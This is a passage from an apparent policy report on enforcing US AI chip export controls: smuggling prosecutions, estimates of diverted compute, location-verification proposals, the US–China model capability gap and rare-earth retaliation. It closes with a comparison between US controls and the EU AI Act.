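### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. News reports identify the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer.

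Prosecutors allege that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers and pose as their final user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that most of these servers went to China, but it gives a value for only part of the diversion, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. News stories often give the company's total purchases as the value of the smuggled goods.

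The defendants allegedly placed thousands of dummy servers in warehouses to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, and later reused some of them to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. The real servers had already gone to China. If this is true, an inspector who only counts servers can miss a diversion worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The case also shows the risk of relying on sellers to screen their customers. Super Micro had a team for this, but prosecutors say one of the company's founders helped to mislead that team.

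Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that some of the alleged customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the charges against him, Chang and Shao have not been proven.

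In a smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. He and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider investigation. Three months after Hsu's plea, BIS began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell H200s to China.

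Another case followed in October 2026, when the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. A Chinese gaming business spun it off, according to Tom's Hardware. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold.

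The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

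BIS announced Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule as citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not say that diversion had occurred. The seven companies now need a license for every item subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial.

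BIS needed to show only a risk, so a lack of evidence does not easily explain the delay. Investigators sometimes postpone a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025.

Rhodium Group describes reports of another explanation. Commerce allegedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, then held up the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it. The joint statement does not mention a pause. The reports came out in November, along with news of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned over the relationship and that Nvidia's board reinstated him hours before BIS announced the listing.

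If the reports are true, the company that sold the chips was able to slow an investigation into where they went. Politics also seems to influence which companies are added to the trade blacklist. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed and the other six companies were the first additions since October 2025. Officials probably found other companies worth listing during those 13 months, but they may have held off to avoid Chinese retaliation while the two governments negotiated over trade.

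The listing still had some effect after Nvidia's own ban because it applies to every supplier, but it cannot recover chips that have already moved.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the Super Micro defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of "Megaspeed and its customers", but the indictment charges three people and not Megaspeed.

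### How many chips were diverted?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, treats chip smuggling as an established fact, according to The Decoder's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Jensen Huang had denied any evidence of diversion. The prosecutions make Huang's position hard to defend, but they do not show how much smuggling there is in total.

*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Because the chips vary in speed, Epoch converts them into the number of H100s with the same computing power. It estimates the total in two ways.

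**Chips leaving the supply chain.** Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news reports covering about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 percent of this computing power. Epoch then lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

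Epoch estimated that about 700,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It multiplied the assumed number of black-market sellers (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added chips that buyers had smuggled in without using these sellers.

Combining the two gives about 660,000 H100 equivalents. The table uses Epoch's figures to compare this with two earlier estimates, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

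| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The CNAS total is much smaller mainly because it covers only one year. The ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates are closer on the number of chips than on computing power because Epoch assumes that smugglers handled more of Nvidia's newer chips. The average smuggled chip has the computing power of about 1.4 H100s in Epoch's estimate, compared with 1.2 in ChinaTalk's.

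The agreement among the three estimates is less reassuring because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch based its model of Chinese sellers on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the mistake probably affects all three.

The ranges are wide largely because it is unclear what share of smuggling investigators and journalists have found. Suppose the known cases put 200,000 H100 equivalents in China. If these cases are 80 percent of all smuggling, the total is 250,000, but if they are 10 percent, it is 2 million. Epoch's middle assumption is about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

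The Megaspeed figure is also uncertain. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allows that none may have gone to China. It also assumes that the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases involve different chips. The December indictment makes some overlap more likely, and any overlap would lower the total for the known cases.

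The *Financial Times* estimated that smugglers sold $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Its reporters used sales contracts, company documents and interviews. Epoch converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100 equivalents. The newspaper's figure is lower partly because it covers a shorter period and includes only the sales its reporters could trace.

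### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

BIS could find missing chips faster if it could verify roughly where chips were. In the main proposal, a trusted server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, would take about 20 milliseconds.

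A chip's location can be checked by timing its reply to a digital challenge. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't be sped up. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It would also have helped in the Super Micro case, because a fake server could not have answered the challenge.

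The Chip Security Act would make such checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A version is now in the annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would let companies use timed signals, regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, or other methods approved by the Commerce Department.

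Opponents raise several objections:

- **Reliability.** A slow network can make a chip in the right place look as if it has moved, and one that is switched off or disconnected can't reply at all. Officials would have to treat a failed check as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of smuggling. The method also works less well near borders, where a chip could be in either of two countries. And it depends on nobody being able to copy a chip's secret code.
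- **Cost.** Someone has to run the servers and investigate failed checks. But the method can use software on existing chips, so manufacturers would not necessarily have to redesign them. Nvidia announced optional location software of its own in December 2025.
- **Privacy.** A customer may not want a foreign government to know where its computers are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that the method protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. The check does not need to read the customer's data, though it does give someone a continuing record of the chip's approximate location.
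- **Foreign buyers' trust.** Customers may suspect that software that locates a chip could also spy on it or switch it off, and Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20. Some industry groups worried that the bill would hurt American sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Companies that support it strongly disputed this in a June 2026 letter.

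Whether buyers would trust chips with location checks depends partly on what they would face otherwise. The Action Fund argues that without the checks, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which send customers to Chinese suppliers, and looser ones, which allow diversion. A data center in Malaysia might well prefer an automatic check to waiting for a license. A buyer in a country where no license is needed, such as Norway, gains less from accepting the check.

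Location checks would not show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia over the internet, the chips would pass every check. These checks are therefore best suited to cases like Megaspeed's, where the main question is whether tens of thousands of chips are still where they should be.

### Informants, inspectors and wider licensing

A large smuggling operation needs brokers, shippers and warehouse workers, and any of them could report it. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a program at BIS to reward people who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants in financial fraud cases 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects.

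Rewards for tips could help most overseas, where BIS has few officers. They could also attract false tips from competitors, and every serious tip takes an investigator's time. Informants in China might be in danger, however large the reward.

BIS therefore needs more investigators to make good use of tips or location checks. The expense is modest compared with what is at stake. BIS reportedly spends $122 million a year on enforcement, less than a quarter of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks of 2025. More investigators would not solve every problem. They would still need permission to work in other countries, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared for an inspection they knew was coming. Unannounced visits and tests of whether the servers work would make such deception harder.

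The November 2026 rule instead requires licenses for more sales to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. This makes violations there easier to prove, because prosecutors no longer have to show that a seller knew the chips would go on to China.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not publish its evidence against each country or show that new license requirements would work better than enforcing the old ones. BIS may have kept evidence secret to protect its investigations, but the secrecy makes it hard for the five governments to know what to fix to get off the list.

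Smugglers can also move to countries the rule does not cover. Each country added to the rule would bring more license applications from ordinary buyers, and the officials who review them share a small budget with the investigators.

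## Have the controls slowed China's AI?

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and its best models are several months behind the best American ones. The controls explain much, but not all, of the shortage of computing power. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to measure because their developers have smuggled chips, rented them abroad and trained on American models' answers.

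### How much compute does each country have?

*Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's overview of its research, estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate combines customs records with data on Chinese production. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75 and 15 percent, but it counted only the supercomputers in its dataset, so the difference does not show that China's share fell.

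Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, which would be about a third of the country's total at the end of 2025. That would put the total at roughly 2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the time, nearly as much compute as all of China.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade press article, relays a South China Morning Post report that these companies would rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The report appeared in October, so it did not account for the November rule on rentals. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's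 AI compute. If that is right, well-enforced controls would have left Chinese developers with about half the compute they have.

Training a large model also requires many chips in one place. Huawei runs a data center in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). This is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects the Huawei site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

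### How much can Huawei make?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output in H100 equivalents will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's (880,000 compared with 23 million).

Epoch arrived at the 1.5 million by working out how many chips Huawei could supply with memory.

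| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from a Chinese maker |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

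That figure may be too low, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei's published plans do not include more of these chips, but it could change those plans if the shortage continued. Epoch estimates that Huawei would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028.

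The think tank CFR reached a similar result from more generous assumptions. It assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found that Huawei would go from producing 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia to 2 percent, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

Neither comparison fully measures the two countries, because Nvidia sells chips all over the world, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei has Chinese competitors such as Cambricon. But these factors would have to change the totals enormously to close a 25-fold gap.

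### What determines the gap in 2030?

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. The transactional policy lets Chinese companies rent compute through US cloud companies, while strict enforcement targets rentals, smuggling and H200 sales. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in each scenario.

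| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The spread in the ratios is easier to understand if we convert them into amounts. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 in every case. Under strict enforcement, China then has about 6 units with slow growth and 20 with fast growth. Under the transactional policy, it has about 20 with slow growth and 33 with fast growth. Fast growth in Chinese chip production adds about 14 units under either policy, and access to American compute adds about the same amount.

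The two assumptions therefore matter about equally. The ratio reaches 17 only when China has neither source, because dividing by a small number gives a large one. (The calculation is rough, since the United States would not have exactly the same total in each case. Chips that American cloud companies rent to Chinese customers are chips that American developers cannot use.)

The growth of Chinese chip production depends mostly on memory and chipmaking machines. Epoch estimates that growth will be slow until 2028 and possibly much faster afterward. In its optimistic case for 2030, China greatly expands its memory factories and Huawei produces between 12 and 18 million H100 equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Strict enforcement would therefore make the most difference over the next two or three years, before those factories are ready.

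Sales of a single powerful chip model could also change the result. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that, with a complete export ban and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below 4. These ratios are not comparable with Rhodium's, which cover all installed computing power rather than one year's new chips.

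### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. To turn test scores into months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

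p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then compares the Chinese model's ability with those of earlier American models. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

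CAISI scores AI models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The gap was very uneven, as a selection of the results shows.

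| Test | GPT-5.5 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

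On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. Developers naturally report the tests they do well on, and they can tune a model for public tests. V4 did badly on two tests that are not public, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used.

CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the export controls, so it may have an interest in the answer. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and an independent estimate by Epoch AI is close to its own. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models in 2026.

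### Why do some reports find almost no gap?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent on the LiveBench ranking in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state newspaper China Daily reported that the figure was about 3 percent by October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), an August study from Rhodium Group, also rates the two countries' models as equal.

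The gap between two models' percentage scores depends heavily on how hard the tests are. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 averaged 2 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5, because both models got nearly everything right. On PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking exercises, it averaged 35 points lower. A ranking with many easy tests will therefore show a small gap between the two models.

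The small gap may be the relevant one for ordinary office work, since customers don't pay extra for ability they don't need, but the hard tests matter more for national security. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

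The British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, then examined Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved full control, the most serious result, in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In the second, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

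K3 still clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, which averaged 11 steps. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Even a model well behind the frontier can be dangerous to a poorly defended company.

### What do Chinese developers say about shortages?

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

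Huawei's customers had trouble using its chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Chinese chips' software, which it describes as unstable and poorly documented. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, an executive at Huawei, which was selling these chips, said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits on compute.

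Other companies report more success. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can now train very large models, although it may take more chips and engineering.

The clearest signs of delay came after BIS restricted foreign rentals in November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers*, Moonshot may go twelve months or more between major models instead of about six, and Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027.

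A delay like Moonshot's would increase a developer's average lag behind the American frontier. Suppose each new model is four months behind when it comes out, and falls another month behind every month until the next release. The developer's best model is then seven months behind on average if releases come every six months, and ten months behind if they come every twelve. This assumes that each new model is as good as it would otherwise have been, which may be too generous if the developer has fewer chips.

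*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a forecast of up to nine months for the gap. These are still predictions, and a developer may also find it convenient to blame US export controls for a delay that would have happened anyway.

### Are the controls the cause?

The evidence that the controls have slowed China's AI is strongest for chip production. Huawei ordered its processors from TSMC and its memory from Samsung until the United States cut it off. Without the controls, it could still do so, as Nvidia can. Its main supplier is now SMIC, China's leading foundry, which cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its newest chips.

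Huawei's chip designs show the effects of the controls. The two processors in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, each measured about 665 square millimeters, and TSMC had reportedly made many of them. Huawei reduced the size to about 400 square millimeters in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950PR, probably because larger processors are more likely to contain a defect. For example, with an average of one randomly placed defect per 500 square millimeters, about 26 percent of the larger processors would be free of defects, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones. The 950PR also has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which Huawei is unlikely to have chosen if it could buy all the fast memory it wanted.

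In a June 2026 analysis published by the Hudson Institute, former Trump administration official David Feith also attributes much of the widening gap between Chinese and American chips to the controls.

The controls are only one reason China has less total compute. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they could not have bought nearly as many chips even in a free market. Beijing's limits on H200 imports kept out still more chips.

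It is much harder to tell how far the controls have held back Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of restrictions opened no lasting gap and that the gap in fact narrowed. That is a fair criticism of what the policy has achieved, but it does not show that the controls had no effect, because the gap might have narrowed further without them. Several other things were also helping Chinese developers at the same time:

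- **Smuggled and rented chips.** Kimi K3 is poor evidence that a Chinese developer can do without American hardware. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that US officials began mapping China's legal rentals of Nvidia chips after K3 drew attention to them.
- **Distillation.** Training on American models' answers can make a Chinese developer's models look good even when the controls have left it short of chips.
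- **Efficient training.** Bloomberg Intelligence describes American laboratories as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips and Chinese ones as taking a leaner approach. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Scarcity probably encouraged this, but companies with less money would have wanted cheaper methods anyway.
- **Industrial policy.** China announced a national plan for chips in 2014, eight years before the broad US controls. Contrary Research reports that it started a state investment fund with $26.1 billion and aimed to lead the world in every part of the industry by 2030. China would have tried to replace American chips in any case, though perhaps with less urgency.

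The first two also explain why past results may not predict future ones. Chinese developers built their 2026 models with chips they had acquired or rented under loosely enforced rules. The memory stockpile was running out as BIS restricted rentals and American developers tried to stop distillation. Parekh describes rentals and distillation as separate sources of American help that Washington and the laboratories moved to cut off in the same month.

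If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the controls will probably be part of the reason. But it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing American models' answers, since both losses began at about the same time. For now, it is reasonable to credit the controls with some of the seven-month lag, but no one has shown how much.

### What have the controls cost American companies?

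Nvidia lost more from the 2025 ban on the H20 than the $4.5 billion it wrote off. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, it sold no H20s in China, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, according to Geopolitechs. Its revenue from data center computing that quarter still grew 50 percent from a year earlier, to $33.8 billion.

Nvidia can replace some of the lost business because it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. IFP, a think tank, reports that Nvidia moved production capacity from the H200 to its newest line, Vera Rubin, to meet American demand. Since the same capacity can produce a more powerful chip, IFP argues that each H200 exported deprives the United States of more computing power than China gains.

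That argument holds only while chips are scarce. If factories catch up with demand, sales to other buyers will no longer make up for lost sales to China, and Nvidia will have less money for research. By then, some Chinese customers may no longer want its products.

The controls have already given Chinese developers and Huawei a reason to work together. Before the controls, a Chinese laboratory could buy Nvidia's chips and use its mature software. Epoch describes how Huawei's software could now improve. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in the software, Huawei corrects them, and the next developer has an easier time. Nvidia built much of its lead this way.

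This process has begun with running models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Tao notes that a widely used free program for serving models lists support for DeepSeek V4-Pro on several Huawei systems.

Epoch thinks Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's, and better software cannot make up for a shortage of memory. So the controls have so far strengthened China's desire for self-reliance more than its ability to achieve it. That could change around 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as planned.

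### Retaliation through rare earths

China can also restrict exports that American companies need. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that US chipmakers get more than 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China. Losing even that share could matter, because a factory can stop for lack of one cheap material if it has no other supplier.

China has used this power in direct response to export controls. BIS announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory on December 2, 2024. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and ammunition.

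The most serious confrontation came in the fall of 2025. In late September, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This requirement was close to a Chinese version of the foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each government suspended its new rule for a year.

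Retaliation is risky for China too. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. But rare earths also go into cars, aircraft and weapons, so a long cutoff could hurt American industries outside AI.

In 2025 the threat was enough to win a concession on enforcement. During the suspension, a Chinese company on the Entity List could again buy many American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The subsidiary still needed a license for advanced AI chips, but it could buy less restricted parts and equipment.

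## How does the European Union's approach differ?

US export controls determine who may obtain chips, chipmaking machines and, for 18 days in June 2026, two of Anthropic's models. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, regulates what AI systems may do to people in Europe. It applies to American, Chinese and European companies alike. The act became law in August 2024, though some of its most important duties do not begin until 2027 or 2028.

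Broadly, the US chip controls protect security and the EU's AI Act protects rights. But the EU also has export controls, and the United States has used its own against companies that help governments persecute people.

| | US export controls on AI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | National security and foreign policy interests | Health, safety and fundamental rights, along with the EU's single market |
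| Against whom or what | Rival states, their companies and anyone who supplies them | Harmful AI systems, whoever makes or uses them |
| Legal means | Licenses, lists of products and buyers, private letters | Bans on some uses, duties for others, fines |
| A company's protection | Limited court review | A hearing before some fines, and court review |
| An affected person's remedy | Almost none | A complaint to a regulator and, for some decisions, an explanation |

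### Whom the act covers

*Article 1* of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, first states the aim of improving the EU's internal market, and then the aim of ensuring "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. The market comes first partly because the EU based the act on its power to harmonize trade rules among its members. The act therefore works much like European safety law for toys or medical devices, but it also requires that products not harm fundamental rights.

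According to the text the Council of the EU published in 2024, the AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. If a bank in Frankfurt sends loan applications to a company in Ohio, which scores them with AI and sends back the results, the Ohio company has to comply even with no office or computer in Europe.

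The foreign direct product rule also applies to foreign companies, but on the basis of the American technology used to make their goods rather than the people their products affect.

The two laws also treat nationality differently. A company in Germany needs a US license to buy advanced chips if its parent is headquartered in China. Under the AI Act, it has the same duties as any other company in Germany. Foreign developers of general-purpose models, including both OpenAI and Alibaba, must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers regulators' questions.

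### Banned practices and high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. The original bans cover:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people on their behavior or personality and then treating them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
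- building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their faces or other biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions

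The last ban has significant exceptions. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and certain crime victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused.

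In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans on AI systems, one covering those that generate child sexual abuse material and the other those that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on December 2. A developer violates them by selling a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The developer's liability depends on what its system can be expected to do, whoever uses it, whereas an exporter's liability usually depends on who the customer is.

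Most of the act's detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. One group, listed in Annex III, includes AI for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The other, under Annex I, is mainly AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical devices. Companies that provide these systems must identify risks to health, safety and rights, and reduce them to an acceptable level.

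Some organizations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. For example, a city that wants AI to help decide who gets housing benefits must describe:

- how, how long and how often it will use the system
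- which groups of people it will affect, and what specific harm they could suffer
- how human staff will oversee it
- what the city will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

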